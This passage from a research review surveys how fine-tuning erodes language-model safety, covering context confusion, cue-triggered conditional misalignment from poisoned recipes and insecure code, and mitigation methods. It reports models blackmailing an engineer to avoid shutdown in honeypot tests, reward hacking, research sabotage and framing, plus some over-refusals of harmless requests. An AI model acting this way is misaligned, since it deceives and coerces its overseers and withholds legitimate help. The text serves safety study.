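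Safety erosion can also be confined to one language. Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, trained six small models on 1,000 harmless examples in each of nine languages. After training in Portuguese, Gemma-3-4B complied with four times as many harmful requests in Portuguese as before. Yet training it in languages other than English generally made it comply with fewer harmful requests in English. A developer who rehearsed and tested only in English could therefore miss the damage in other languages.

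### Tool calls and long conversations

An agent can refuse a request in words and still carry it out. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, observed this in all six models they tested. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) found that a model's refusal rate in chat poorly predicted the safety of its tool calls. In the worst cases, models made unsafe calls for 66% of the requests they had refused in chat.

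In *Before Retrieval Begins*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) tested whether training on written refusals also changes tool calls. They fine-tuned seven open models on 80 harmful requests with plain-text refusals and 80 harmless requests with helpful answers. None of the training data contained tool calls. They then gave each model a tool for reading web pages and 296 new harmful requests, each including a relevant web address.

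The models originally called the tool for 70% to 90% of harmful requests. That share fell by 19.6 percentage points for Llama-3.1-8B, 54.8 for Hermes-3 and 61.5 for Mistral-Nemo-12B, so many harmful calls remained. The models still used the tool for at least 94.9% of harmless requests.

The other four models gave no clean evidence of transfer. Two stopped using the tool even for harmless requests, one repeated fragments of tool calls, and one made fewer harmful calls but also fewer harmless ones. The researchers trained each model only once. Their tool could only read a page, so the results may not apply to tools that send messages or spend money. Agent developers should therefore rehearse and test safe tool use directly.

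Long conversations remain largely untested. All the language experiments above used single messages, and Neuwinger and colleagues list longer exchanges as future work. Success on single messages doesn't show whether a model has learned a general rule or a cue that works only when a request is openly harmful from the start.

### Good behaviour in the wrong place

The unrehearsed situations discussed so far have all involved harmful requests. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2026) covers ordinary questions whose right answer depends on the context. For example, a researcher should usually keep raw data so that others can check the results, but a mobile app that keeps all its users' data may violate their privacy. Context confusion occurs when a model applies behaviour that is right in the training context to another context where it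 is wrong.

The researchers built three pairs of datasets, each with 1,000 training examples and 1,000 test questions written by GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Area | Training examples | Test questions |
|---|---|---|
| Gender equality | Choosing animals by sex in farming and breeding | Fair treatment of men and women, for example at work |
| Privacy | Keeping or sharing research data and open-source code | Handling personal data, such as that of an app's users |
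| Physical safety | Factual descriptions of dangerous acts, such as animals jumping from cliffs | Safety advice for people |

They removed the training examples that a judge model labeled misaligned, generally less than 1% of the total. They then fine-tuned four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. A judge model scored each answer for misalignment from 0 to 100, and scores of 70 or above counted as misaligned. The table shows the percentage of misaligned answers before and after training on the matching dataset, averaged over three runs.

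| Model | Gender equality | Privacy | Physical safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.6 → 34.4 | 1.0 → 11.9 | 6.9 → 18.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.6 → 29.2 | 0.2 → 15.3 | 6.3 → 17.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3.0 → 43.6 | 2.4 → 31.2 | 25.8 → 31.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | 3.4 → 51.1 | 2.2 → 28.2 | 20.9 → 27.2 |

In one privacy example, Llama-3-8B was trained on an answer recommending that a wildlife survey keep the background sounds in its recordings. The matching test question was whether a smart-home service should get explicit consent before doing the same. Before training, the model recommended getting consent. Afterward, it recommended keeping the raw recordings and didn't mention consent, although it added that the homeowner should control the archive.

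Training on one area usually did little damage in the other two. The main exception was Llama-3.2-3B, whose share of misaligned privacy answers rose from 2.4% to 13.0% after the physical-safety training. No model gave more than 2% misaligned answers on the open-ended questions commonly used to detect emergent misalignment. A developer who filtered the data for bad examples and ran general alignment tests would probably notice nothing wrong.

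Shared wording explains only part of the effect. Bakman and colleagues paraphrased the privacy questions to differ as much as possible from the originals. In another version, they removed the 20 words that most strongly triggered the learned answers. Misalignment fell but stayed well above its starting level for all four models.

These rates don't estimate how often ordinary updates cause context confusion, because the researchers designed the test questions to mirror the training data. They found a milder form of it in models trained on Dolly data. They picked out 391 Dolly examples in which the answer reasonably chooses between options, such as which vehicles to avoid to prevent a flat tyre. Training on these made models more likely to choose between groups of people, such as job applicants described only as older, disabled or immigrant. Training on 391 random Dolly examples had a smaller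 effect.

### General and targeted examples

Bakman and colleagues then tried rehearsal, mixing 500 to 4,000 general safety examples into the 1,000 research-data examples. They separately tried the 2,483 examples from Bianchi and colleagues. Neither set reliably reduced misaligned privacy answers. At 4,000 examples, safety data already made up 80% of the mixture ($r$ = 80%), so more of the same data is unlikely to help. General examples gave modest improvements in a few other cases, such as gender equality on the Qwen models.

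Targeted examples worked with far less data. The researchers paired some of the test questions with good answers, mixed these into training and tested on the remaining questions. For privacy, 50 examples (an $r$ of 4.8%) returned misalignment to its original level. It took 25 for gender equality. For physical safety, it took 50 for the Qwen models and 10 for the Llama models, which had less damage to undo.

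This is close to a best case, because the rehearsed and tested questions came from the same generated set. A developer who wrote privacy examples independently might need more of them. The developer should also check that the model still gives researchers the right advice, because the fix could cause the opposite confusion.

If a developer discovers the problem only after training, examples in the prompt can help. Showing the model 2 to 32 good answers from the affected area nearly eliminated the misalignment, except for Llama-3-8B on gender equality. An instruction to pay attention to context was much less effective, reducing misaligned privacy answers by at most 6 percentage points and sometimes increasing misalignment in the other areas.

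### Similar questions inside the model

Bakman and colleagues traced context confusion to the way models represent questions. Before fine-tuning, the test questions produced activations very similar to those of the matching training questions, and fine-tuning shifted both sets of activations in similar directions. Activations for questions from Dolly and XSTest were less similar to those for the training questions, and their shifts were less similar too.

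A simplified calculation shows why this can happen. Suppose one layer turns a question's activations $h$ into $hW$. Training on a question with activations $h_0$ changes $W$ by $h_0^\top u$, where $u$ is the direction in which the update moves the output. Any other question then shifts by

$$h\,h_0^\top u = (h \cdot h_0)\,u.$$

If all activations have length 1 and the smart-home question has an overlap $h \cdot h_0$ of 0.9 with the wildlife question, it receives 90% of the wildlife question's shift. A rehearsed example with activations $g$ can correct the response to the smart-home question only in proportion to $h \cdot g$. If that overlap is 0.1, the smart-home question receives only 10% of the correction. This would explain why 50 targeted examples worked better than 4,000 general ones, although the researchers did not test whether this is why the general data failed.

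To test whether the shift causes the bad answers, the researchers measured the average shift that fine-tuning produced in the training questions' activations and added it to the test questions' activations in the original model. The model then gave significantly more misaligned answers than with a random shift. They also found a direction associated with misaligned answers in each of the three areas. These directions were nearly at right angles to one another, whereas earlier work on emergent misalignment had found similarities above 0.8 between datasets. Context confusion therefore doesn't seem to come from a single tendency towards bad behaviour that one set of good examples could suppress.

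A final experiment made the training questions less similar to the test questions by subtracting the test questions' average activations during fine-tuning. This substantially reduced misalignment in most cases. However, the models also learned the training data less well. Their average loss fell from 3.99 to 1.32, compared with 0.94 without the subtraction, so weaker learning may explain some of the improvement.

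### Where rehearsal can be expected to work

One safety example restored refusals across many kinds of harm, but thousands did not preserve good privacy advice. This may be because the two tasks require the model to recognise different things. Harmful requests seem to share an internal signal that remains after fine-tuning, and refusing is suitable for most of them. The smart-home question isn't harmful, and refusing to answer it would be unhelpful. The model has to recognise that personal recordings call for different advice from wildlife recordings, and training it to refuse malware requests doesn't teach it this distinction.

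The experiments also differed in timing. Zhang and colleagues trained on safety data after the damage, while Bakman and colleagues mixed it into the update. Nobody appears to have tested whether a short round of general safety training after the update would reverse context confusion.

A small, varied set of refusals can protect against openly harmful requests well beyond those in its examples, though with gaps in some languages, formats and uses of tools. For judgements that depend on context, the examples need to come from the affected context, which the developer may not know. Inspecting the new data for bad examples won't reveal that context, because every example may be good.

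A developer can search for vulnerable contexts by reversing the way Bakman and colleagues built their tests. A language model can write questions that resemble a sample of the new training examples but for which the same behaviour would be wrong. The developer then compares the trained model's answers to these questions before and after the update, and rehearses good answers wherever they have become worse. This search takes little effort, but it can find only the contexts that the language model generates.

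## Misbehaviour that survives mixing and appears only in certain contexts

In Bakman and colleagues' experiments, all the training data that caused context confusion was good. A different problem, conditional misalignment, can arise when some of the new data is bad and a developer mixes in good examples to offset it. The model learns to behave well in general but badly when a prompt contains a cue, which is a feature the prompt shares with the bad examples. Ordinary tests often miss this because their prompts don't contain the cue.

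In *Conditional misalignment* (April 2026), Dubiński, Betley and colleagues tested three remedies for emergent misalignment: mixing in good data, training on good data afterwards, and inoculation prompting, in which an instruction during training makes the bad behaviour seem acceptable. The remedies removed most or all of the misbehaviour on standard questions, but cues could still bring some of it back.

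### Poisoned fish recipes

In one experiment, the researchers had a language model write poisonous recipes for fish and seafood dishes, such as baked cod with crushed oleander leaves, and safe recipes for other dishes. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of these recipes in which 10%, 20% or 30% were poisonous.

They then asked eight open-ended questions that are often used to detect emergent misalignment. Each question had an ordinary version and a version about fish or the sea. The table gives the percentage of GPT-4o's answers to three of these questions that were misaligned after it was trained with 20% poisonous recipes.

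| Question | Ordinary version | Sea version |
|---|---|---|
| How to make a quick buck (in the maritime industry) | 0 | 4.3 |
| What to do when bored on a road trip (or a fishing trip) | 0 | 8.7 |
| Which historical figures to invite to dinner (or a seafood dinner) | 0 | 1.4 |

The researchers discarded any answer that was a recipe, so the remaining bad answers show that the behaviour had spread from cooking to other subjects. GPT-4o did as well as before on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, when the questions didn't mention fish.

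A constructed example shows why the safe recipes didn't prevent this. Let $z$ be 1 if a prompt mentions fish and 0 if it doesn't, and suppose the model misbehaves with probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(b+cz)}}.$$

The safe recipes all have $z=0$, so training on them only lowers $b$, while the poisonous ones all have $z=1$ and raise $b+c$. With $b=-5$ and $c=10$, the model misbehaves 0.7% of the time without fish and 99.3% of the time with it, which fits both kinds of recipe almost perfectly. Adding more safe recipes without fish lowers $b$ further, but $c$ can rise to keep $b+c$ high. Only safe recipes with fish would lower $b+c$.

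Misbehaviour was less confined to prompts with the cue in GPT-4.1. Dubiński and colleagues write in their main text that models gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions at any mixture, but their appendix shows that GPT-4.1 gave some even when poisonous recipes made up 10% of the data. Misbehaviour without a cue became more common as the share of bad data grew.

### Insecure code among ordinary chats

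The recipes all had the same form, but a real training mixture combines very different kinds of data. The researchers therefore mixed insecure code with ordinary conversations in which the assistant was helpful, harmless and honest. The user messages came from a public Anthropic dataset, and GPT-4.1 wrote the final answers.

The model answered the eight standard questions with and without a system prompt telling it to fill in a template and format its answer as a Python string. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers, averaged over the questions and three training runs.

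| Insecure code in the mixture | GPT-4o: no cue | GPT-4o: coding prompt | GPT-4.1: no cue | GPT-4.1: coding prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Below 0.4 | 22.3 | Below 2.1 | 31.2 |
| 90% | Below 0.4 | 25.0 | Below 2.1 | 43.3 |

Without the coding prompt, even a model trained on 90% insecure code looked almost perfectly aligned. Raising the share of good chats from 10% to 80% lowered the misalignment rate with the coding prompt by only 2.7 percentage points for GPT-4o and 12.1 for GPT-4.1. Some misalignment remained even when insecure code made up only 5% of the mixture.

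The cue didn't have to match the training data exactly. Placing the question inside a web-application template also brought out misaligned answers, and a note that the user was a Python programmer had a weaker effect. The researchers found the same pattern in DeepSeek-V3.1, an open-weight model. When they replaced the insecure code with bad security advice, a request to explain things to a complete beginner was enough to bring out misaligned answers.

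The averages hide uneven results on individual questions. When the researchers offered GPT-4o one wish, the rate of misaligned answers under the coding prompt didn't rise steadily with the share of insecure code. On some questions the rate peaked at an intermediate share and then fell, and on others it jumped past a threshold. To check this, they trained six models at each of 20%, 50% and 90% insecure code, and the confidence intervals at the peak and the trough didn't overlap. Testing only one or two questions could therefore make a mixture with less bad data look worse than one with more, or miss the misalignment entirely.

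### Cues without mixing

A model can tie its misbehaviour to a cue even when its training data contains no good examples. Saxena (2026), in *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment*, trained three open models with 8 to 14 billion parameters on bad medical advice alone. Every training prompt ended with an instruction to put the answer between two tags. The trained models gave misaligned answers to between 12.2% and 22.8% of open-ended questions with that instruction, and to at most 1.0% without it. Adding good medical examples that lacked the instruction made little difference to either rate.

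One possible explanation is that the models were already aligned and behaved well on prompts without the instruction. No training example trained them to behave differently on those prompts, so adding good examples without the instruction would mostly repeat what the models already do.

The separation was weaker for other subjects. After training on risky financial advice, the models gave misaligned answers 6% to 16% of the time without the cue and 21% to 40% with it. Saxena suggests that ideas such as risk and return occur in so many contexts that a model can't easily confine what it learns about them.

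### Good examples afterwards

Dubiński and colleagues also trained models on insecure code and then on 100, 1,000 or 10,000 good chats. After 10,000 chats, GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. With the coding prompt, the rate was about ten times higher but still only 0.41%, or roughly 10 answers in 2,400, while the original GPT-4o gave none.

The later training didn't remove the problem completely, but it worked far better than mixing had. Experiments on OpenAI's models by Qi and colleagues and by Zhang and colleagues suggested the same about refusals. Dubiński and colleagues' comparison between mixing and later training isn't controlled either, because they didn't match the amounts of good and bad data in the two experiments. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1 also kept some misalignment under the coding prompt, even though DeepSeek was trained on up to 43,000 good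 chats.

Apparent repairs can also depend on superficial features of the good data. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again. About 40 safe examples seemed to realign the model, and it stayed aligned through the second round of risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, most of the rapid realignment disappeared, and the second round of risky advice could misalign the model again. Developers testing a repair should therefore use good examples that resemble the bad ones in length and format.

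### Safe in chat, unsafe as an agent

The nearest evidence from a production-like setting comes from *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025), an Anthropic paper. The researchers studied models that had learned reward hacking (getting a high score by exploiting flaws in how a task is graded) and had become more broadly misaligned as a result.

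They then gave the models safety training with reinforcement learning from human feedback, on prompts that resembled ordinary chats. According to Dubiński and colleagues, misalignment fell to zero on chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on some tests in which the model acted as an agent. This isn't a test of mixing, because the safety training came after the bad behaviour. But it shows the same weakness in a more realistic pipeline, since the safety training covered conversations and the misbehaviour survived in the kind of work where the model had learned it.

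Anthropic has also used inoculation prompting in training Claude. MacDiarmid and colleagues reported that it cut emergent misalignment by 75% to 90%. In smaller experiments by Dubiński and colleagues, however, the inoculation prompt became a cue for misaligned behaviour, and harmless system prompts could also trigger it. After training on insecure code with an instruction to be malicious and evil, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers when told to be truth-seeking or direct. The two teams' methods differed in several ways. For example, Anthropic's models learned from their own attempts and reasoned before answering.

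### How much mixing still helps

Mixing can greatly reduce misbehaviour even when the cue is present. Mai and Kaczér (2026) measured this in *ContextLift* by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 5,400 examples of bad security, legal or medical advice. They added general good examples equal to 20% of the bad data, an $r$ of 16.7%. Kaczér and colleagues' earlier study had found that this kind of mixing worked well on standard questions.

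Their cues were single sentences about the user's situation. For example, a user might mention changing the company's admin passwords and then ask how to make a quick buck. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers over three training runs.

| Training data | Security: no cue | Security: cue | Legal: no cue | Legal: cue | Medical: no cue | Medical: cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad advice only | 36.0 | 63.4 | 37.7 | 69.5 | 34.4 | 75.3 |
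| With general good examples | 1.9 | 18.9 | 2.9 | 41.9 | 5.6 | 58.2 |
| With ContextLift | 1.2 | 2.6 | 1.7 | 6.1 | 6.0 | 12.8 |

General examples removed 84% to 95% of the misalignment without a cue, but only 23% to 70% of it with one. (The second range may be too high, because about 40% of the cued answers from the models trained on bad advice alone were incoherent and the researchers excluded them.)

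ContextLift, the method in the last row, puts the cue into good examples. A simple program takes the opening sentences of random prompts in the customer's data, stopping before the first request, and adds them to the start of the prompts in copies of ordinary good examples. The answers don't change. For example, a question about a film character's Instagram account might follow a sentence about security alerts on the user's laptop. These copies replace half of the added examples, so the total amount of data stays the same. The developer doesn't need to know which of the customer's examples are bad or what they are about.

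In the fish example, this means adding good answers with $z=1$. The model can then no longer fit the data by misbehaving whenever the cue appears, and its behaviour has to depend on what the user asks for.

Mai and Kaczér tested which part of the method mattered. Copies without an added sentence did no better than the general examples, so repetition didn't explain the improvement. Copies with opening sentences from everyday conversations lowered the cued rates to 6.0%, 15.3% and 22.3%. This was about three quarters of the improvement that ContextLift made over plain copies. Most of the benefit therefore came from showing the model good answers after some description of a user's situation, and the rest came from matching that description to the subject of the bad data.

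ContextLift also worked when only a tenth of the customer's data was bad. Compared with using general examples, it lowered the rate of misbehaviour on cued prompts from 7.5% to 2.0% for security, from 13.9% to 2.1% for law and from 18.3% to 4.1% for medicine. On four harmless tasks, it scored at most 1.3 points below ordinary fine-tuning, or better.

ContextLift doesn't make the model give good advice on the trained subject, though. After training on the purely bad datasets, at least 92.9% of answers to new questions on that subject were still misaligned. In many of the remaining failures on other questions, the model also gave bad advice, responding to the cue sentence instead of answering the question. The researchers tested only one model. They couldn't test whether ContextLift protects against coding cues, because insecure code barely misaligned that model.

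### Training on the model's own answers

Dubiński and colleagues found that on-policy data reduced conditional misalignment in some experiments, but those experiments tested inoculation prompting, and the on-policy answers were the bad ones. For example, they trained models on wrong answers to trivia questions, with a system prompt that asked for wrong answers, and then used the same prompt as a cue. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers to the standard questions.

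| Model | Trained on another model's wrong answers | Trained on its own wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 21.6 | 11.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 18.4 | 2.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 16.1 | 15.1 |

(The system prompt for GPT-4.1 was worded differently from the one for the other two.)

In another test, the user asked for insecure code for teaching purposes. GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers to 8.0% of questions with a similar classroom framing after training on Claude's code, and to none after training on its own. But without such framing, GPT-4.1 was more misaligned on standard questions after training on its own bad security advice (76.8%) than after training on Qwen's (56.3%).

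None of this shows that on-policy *safety* examples prevent conditional misalignment. The insecure-code mixtures are weak evidence that they aren't enough. GPT-4.1 had written the good chat answers itself, but after training on a mixture with 20% insecure code, it was still misaligned 31.2% of the time with a coding prompt. No mixture used good answers from another model for comparison, so the on-policy answers may still have helped.

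### Harmless updates

All the mixtures above contained deliberately bad examples, so these results don't show that a harmless update makes a model conditionally misaligned. As a control, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on secure code and tested it with the classroom framing that had brought out misalignment in the insecure-code models. The misalignment rate stayed near zero, which is evidence against such an effect.

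Two things make this less reassuring for developers. A dataset that looks harmless can contain unnoticed bad examples, such as insecure code in a large collection of programming answers, and good data from other sources will then dilute them, as in the experiments. Harmless training can also erode refusals more in one context than another, as it did with Lyu and colleagues' prompt templates. This loss of refusals isn't emergent misalignment, but testing without the training template would underestimate it in the same way.

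Evaluations can also overstate misalignment. *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* describes a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that appeared emergently misaligned after training on several harmless datasets. Reading the answers by hand showed that the usual scoring method had overcounted misaligned answers, because it included kinds of answer that didn't reflect any broad change in behaviour.

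### Testing with features of the update data

The cues that trigger the misbehaviour are hard to guess without seeing the training data, but a developer who has the data can copy them into test prompts. Possible cues include the system prompt, the template, the subject, typical descriptions of the user's situation and the required answer format. The most likely ones are features that appear throughout the new data and nowhere in the safety data.

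For each feature, the developer can write three versions of every test question: one without a cue, one with the feature, and one with an unrelated sentence of similar length. The unrelated sentence helps the developer tell whether the model is reacting to the feature or just to extra text. In Mai and Kaczér's tests, the unrelated sentence used in place of the password sentence was about reorganising recipe cards.

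The original model should answer the same questions, because a cue can change the question itself. If $M$ is the share of misaligned answers, the effect of the update is

$$\left(M_{\text{cue}} - M_{\text{plain}}\right)_{\text{after}} - \left(M_{\text{cue}} - M_{\text{plain}}\right)_{\text{before}}.$$

The same calculation works for refusals, with attack success rates in place of $M$. Questions that have become requests for advice on the trained subject are also worth separating, because a bad answer to one may be the narrow behaviour in the training data rather than a sign of something broader.

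Detecting rare failures takes many samples. At the 0.41% rate that remained in GPT-4o after 10,000 good chats, a developer would need to sample about 730 answers for a 95% chance of seeing at least one misaligned answer. The samples should cover many questions, because the effect varied so much between questions.

Automated search can find cues that nobody thought of. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) built a tool called SURF to do this in *Chunky Post-Training*. It starts from a description of a failure, such as refusing a harmless request, and a list of prompt properties drawn from a training dataset. A language model writes prompts that combine up to five of these properties, the tested model answers them, and a judge scores the answers. The next round favours properties from the prompts that produced the worst answers.

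SURF found accidental links between prompt features and behaviours in commercial models from late 2025. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused an ordinary programming request, apparently because it mentioned invoices and vouchers. Claude Haiku 4.5 denied that 5 + 8 = 13 and then gave 13 as the correct answer. These failures show that frontier models can also tie a behaviour to the wrong feature of a prompt, although they weren't emergent misalignment. A developer could run the same search using properties taken from the update data.

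Examining the model's internal features might also help. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) identified a feature associated with a "toxic persona" that became more active when as little as 5% of the training data was incorrect. Monitoring this feature could flag a suspicious dataset before anyone has found the cue that triggers the misbehaviour, but researchers would still need to check whether the feature stays visible when good data has hidden the misbehaviour.

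## Rehearsing values and reasons as well as refusals

A buffer of refusals trains a model to handle harmful requests. Most conversations contain no such request, but a model can still behave badly in them by flattering the user, inventing a source, treating one job applicant less fairly than another or passing on private details. An agent can also do harm while carrying out an ordinary instruction. The loss on stored refusals doesn't rise when an update makes these behaviors worse. A bare refusal also gives no reason that the model could apply to a new case.

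Most of the evidence on rehearsal concerns only refusals, sometimes with a test of over-refusal, so it doesn't show that the same methods preserve honesty, fairness or privacy. The few exceptions include Kaczér and colleagues' tests with open-ended questions and Bakman and colleagues' finding that good privacy advice needed privacy examples.

### Five kinds of replay material

The table gives an invented example of each kind of material, all on the subject of tracking people.

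| Material | Prompt | Text the model learns to produce |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | How do I hide a tracker in my ex-wife's car? | I won't help with that. |
| Helpful answer to a delicate request | My father has dementia and gets lost on walks. How can I track him? | A GPS watch is the simplest option. Explain it to him first if he can follow. |
| Advice on a dilemma, with reasons | Our van trackers show that a driver keeps visiting a cancer clinic. Should I tell my boss before she decides on promotions? | No. The trackers are there to manage deliveries, and the driver's health is for the driver to disclose. |
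| Document about the model's principles | None | A magazine article explaining that the assistant helps families care for relatives but won't help anyone follow a person in secret, and why |
| Statement by the model about itself | Would you help someone spy on their partner? | No. I'm an AI model, and I also care about people outside the conversation. |

The first two examples distinguish harmful from legitimate tracking. The third gives a reason (people shared the information for another purpose) that also applies to medical files and school records.

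Four of the five fit the supervised loss used so far, which counts only the answer. A document has no prompt, so the model trains on every token $d_t$ of the document $d$:

$$L_{\text{doc}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{d}\left[-\sum_t \log p(d_t \mid d_{<t};\ \theta)\right].$$

Documents therefore make up a larger share of the training text than of the examples. If a developer adds 500 documents of 2,500 tokens each to 5,000 task answers of 200 tokens each, the documents are 9.1% of the examples but 56% of the text that the model trains on. The 500 short refusals in the earlier example made up about 1% of the text. A developer who mixes these materials should set their shares by tokens.

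### Reasons in Claude's alignment training

The most detailed evidence on values and reasons comes from *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic study of initial alignment training that did not test replay.

The study began with the finding that models in fictional ethical dilemmas sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude why*, Anthropic's shorter account of the same work, reports that Claude Opus 4 did so up to 96% of the time. Kutasov and colleagues concluded that the main cause was a gap in the training data. Nearly all of Claude 4's alignment data was ordinary chats without tools, and the model had not learned how to behave as an agent.

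They tried several ways to fill this gap and tested the results with honeypots, scenarios that give a model an opportunity to misbehave. The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved, averaged over tests of blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

| Additional training data | Tokens | Misaligned (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22 |
| Similar honeypots, with answers that avoid the bad action | 30 million | 15 |
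| Similar honeypots, with answers that also discuss ethics | 30 million | About 3 |
| The same kind of answers, more of them | 85 million | About 1 |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million | About 1 |

Training on thousands of examples of the right action, in scenarios very like the test, had little effect. Training on answers that explained the choice worked much better. The researchers generated these answers with an added instruction about ethics and openness, which they removed before training.

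The last row is the most surprising. In the "difficult advice" data, a user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a rule or evading oversight, and Claude advised the user in a chat. The model never faced the dilemma itself in this data, yet it behaved as well in the honeypots as it did after training on 28 times as much data that closely matched them.

It also did better on a broader automated assessment of misbehaviour, where the honeypot training brought no improvement. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on such honeypots, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in situations far from its training data it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

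The advice data was closer to the test than its format suggests. To generate it, the researchers first described the failure that worried them, a model taking extreme action to advance its own interests, and asked Claude for relevant principles. The result is therefore good evidence that lessons can carry over from advice to action, but weaker evidence that they carry over to kinds of misbehaviour nobody had in mind.

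The quality of the answers also mattered. In the last step, Claude rewrote each answer after comparing it with the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should think and act. Without this step, the misalignment rate was 19%, hardly better than with no extra training. Revision also produced nearly all the improvement in Fang and colleagues' generated refusals.

### Documents, stories and later training

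Kutasov and colleagues also trained base models on documents about the constitution and on fictional stories about AIs behaving well, followed by ordinary chat data. A large collection of both lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. The rate was still falling when the collection reached 350 million tokens. These figures aren't comparable with those in the table, because the models and the rest of their training differed.

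Models learned the contents of the constitution better from documents than from the same material recast as questions and answers, though the difference was smaller on open-ended questions about values. What they learned was also partly tied to the name Claude. Sonnet 4 misbehaved more in one honeypot when the scenario gave it another name, and even Opus 4.5 gave different answers to "what does Claude think" and "what do you think". A company that renames its model during an update should therefore test the model's behavior under the new name.

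To see whether the improvements would last, the researchers prepared four versions of a smaller Claude model and gave them all further reinforcement learning. The versions that started out better aligned kept their lead throughout, both in avoiding misbehaviour and in behaving admirably. However, this later training used tasks meant to make the model harmless, so it doesn't show whether the lead would last through fine-tuning on thousands of medical summaries or database queries.

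The study suggests adding advice on dilemmas, with explanations, to the replay data, but the amount it used can't simply be copied. Three million tokens would be three times as many as in the 5,000 short task answers in the example above. It is also unclear whether material that teaches a value preserves it efficiently. A model that already gives good advice may need only a few examples, or it may lose its good conduct in settings that the examples don't cover.

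Seven months later, another Anthropic researcher, Lindsey (2026), wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Anthropic had by then used the methods of *Teaching Claude Why* on every production model since Opus 4.5, so this judgement presumably covers models trained with them. The two accounts are compatible, because the effects of training on well-chosen data can carry over to a distant test even if those of much alignment training do not. But a developer shouldn't assume that a buffer of wise advice will protect everything it describes.

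### Principles that a model states but doesn't follow

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) tested how well principles learned from documents withstand later fine-tuning. The experiment used an invented world in which a model assigns ships to trade routes. One set of documents described dispatchers who follow a charter with seven rules, and another described dispatchers who maximise profit.

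They trained GLM-4.5-Air, an open model of about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens about the charter, then on general instructions. They then trained it on 8,192 examples of choosing a ship, in which the charter and profit always led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. The researchers then repeated the last stage but replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones that put profit first, and the model followed the charter only 13% of the time.

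The two versions were nearly indistinguishable in conversation. Both could state the rules and said they preferred following them to making a profit. A developer who asked the updated model about its principles would have found nothing wrong.

Rules that appeared only in documents also had a limited effect. In another experiment, the final examples demonstrated five of the seven rules. GLM followed the other two 53% of the time after training on charter documents that covered them, compared with 19% after training on unrelated documents. For the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, the figures were 37% and 26%. The gains shrank when the researchers left descriptions of those two rules in the documents but removed the demonstrations.

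This is a severe test, because the 164 examples directly contradict the charter. Baines and colleagues also used a short version of post-training, and they caution that their methods may differ from those of frontier companies. They trained on the documents before the final stage instead of mixing them into it, so the experiment measures how fragile the lesson is without replay. The experiment still suggests that a buffer of principles should include demonstrations of each important principle, and that a developer should test what the model does as well as what it says.

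### How values drift

Training on harmless data can also weaken a value. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 3,000 synthetic documents that associated helpful AI assistants with compassion for animals. They chose this value partly because ordinary alignment training includes little about it. The model scored 77% on 26 questions about animal welfare, compared with 40% when trained instead on questions and answers with similar content.

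The documents' advantage disappeared after 5,000 examples of unrelated instruction training, although the paper's list of contributions describes the gains as surviving later fine-tuning. The initial comparison was also uneven, since the model trained on 5.12 million tokens of documents but only 0.19 million tokens of answers. Brazilek and Tidmarsh suggest that such values may need "explicit preservation strategies". Replaying some of the documents during the instruction training would be a natural one to try.

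The animal questions have a preferred kind of answer. On many political questions a developer may not want the model to take any particular side, but still needs to know whether an update has changed its answers. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, devised a measure for this. They collected 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion, and sampled five answers to each. GPT-4o estimated the probability that an answer supported, opposed or stayed neutral on the topic. For a topic $T$ and a stance $s$, let $v(T)_s$ be the average of these probabilities. The drift is

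$$M_s(T) = v_{\text{after}}(T)_s - v_{\text{before}}(T)_s.$$

The researchers also recorded drift time, the fraction of training that passes before the stance comes close to its highest or lowest level.

They applied these measures to the first post-training of Llama 3 and Qwen3 base models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. On immigration, the 3-billion-parameter Llama's neutral share rose by 0.38 after training on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. Most of this change came within the first 9% of training. Training on Alpaca hardly changed the neutral share but raised support by 0.15. Both datasets are meant to teach general helpfulness, yet they moved the same model towards different stances.

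Fine-tuning on Alpaca also eroded refusals in several earlier experiments. A buffer of refusals might prevent that damage but not the change in stance. Bhatia and colleagues didn't test this, and their models had no earlier value training to forget.

Their experiments on preference training used pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Training on two popular datasets with three common methods barely changed the models' stances, probably because the two answers in each pair usually expressed similar values and differed more in style. When the answers in each pair were written to take opposite sides, direct preference optimisation shifted stances considerably, especially in the direction the model already leaned. Replaying preference pairs is therefore unlikely to protect a value unless the preferred answer respects it and the rejected one doesn't.

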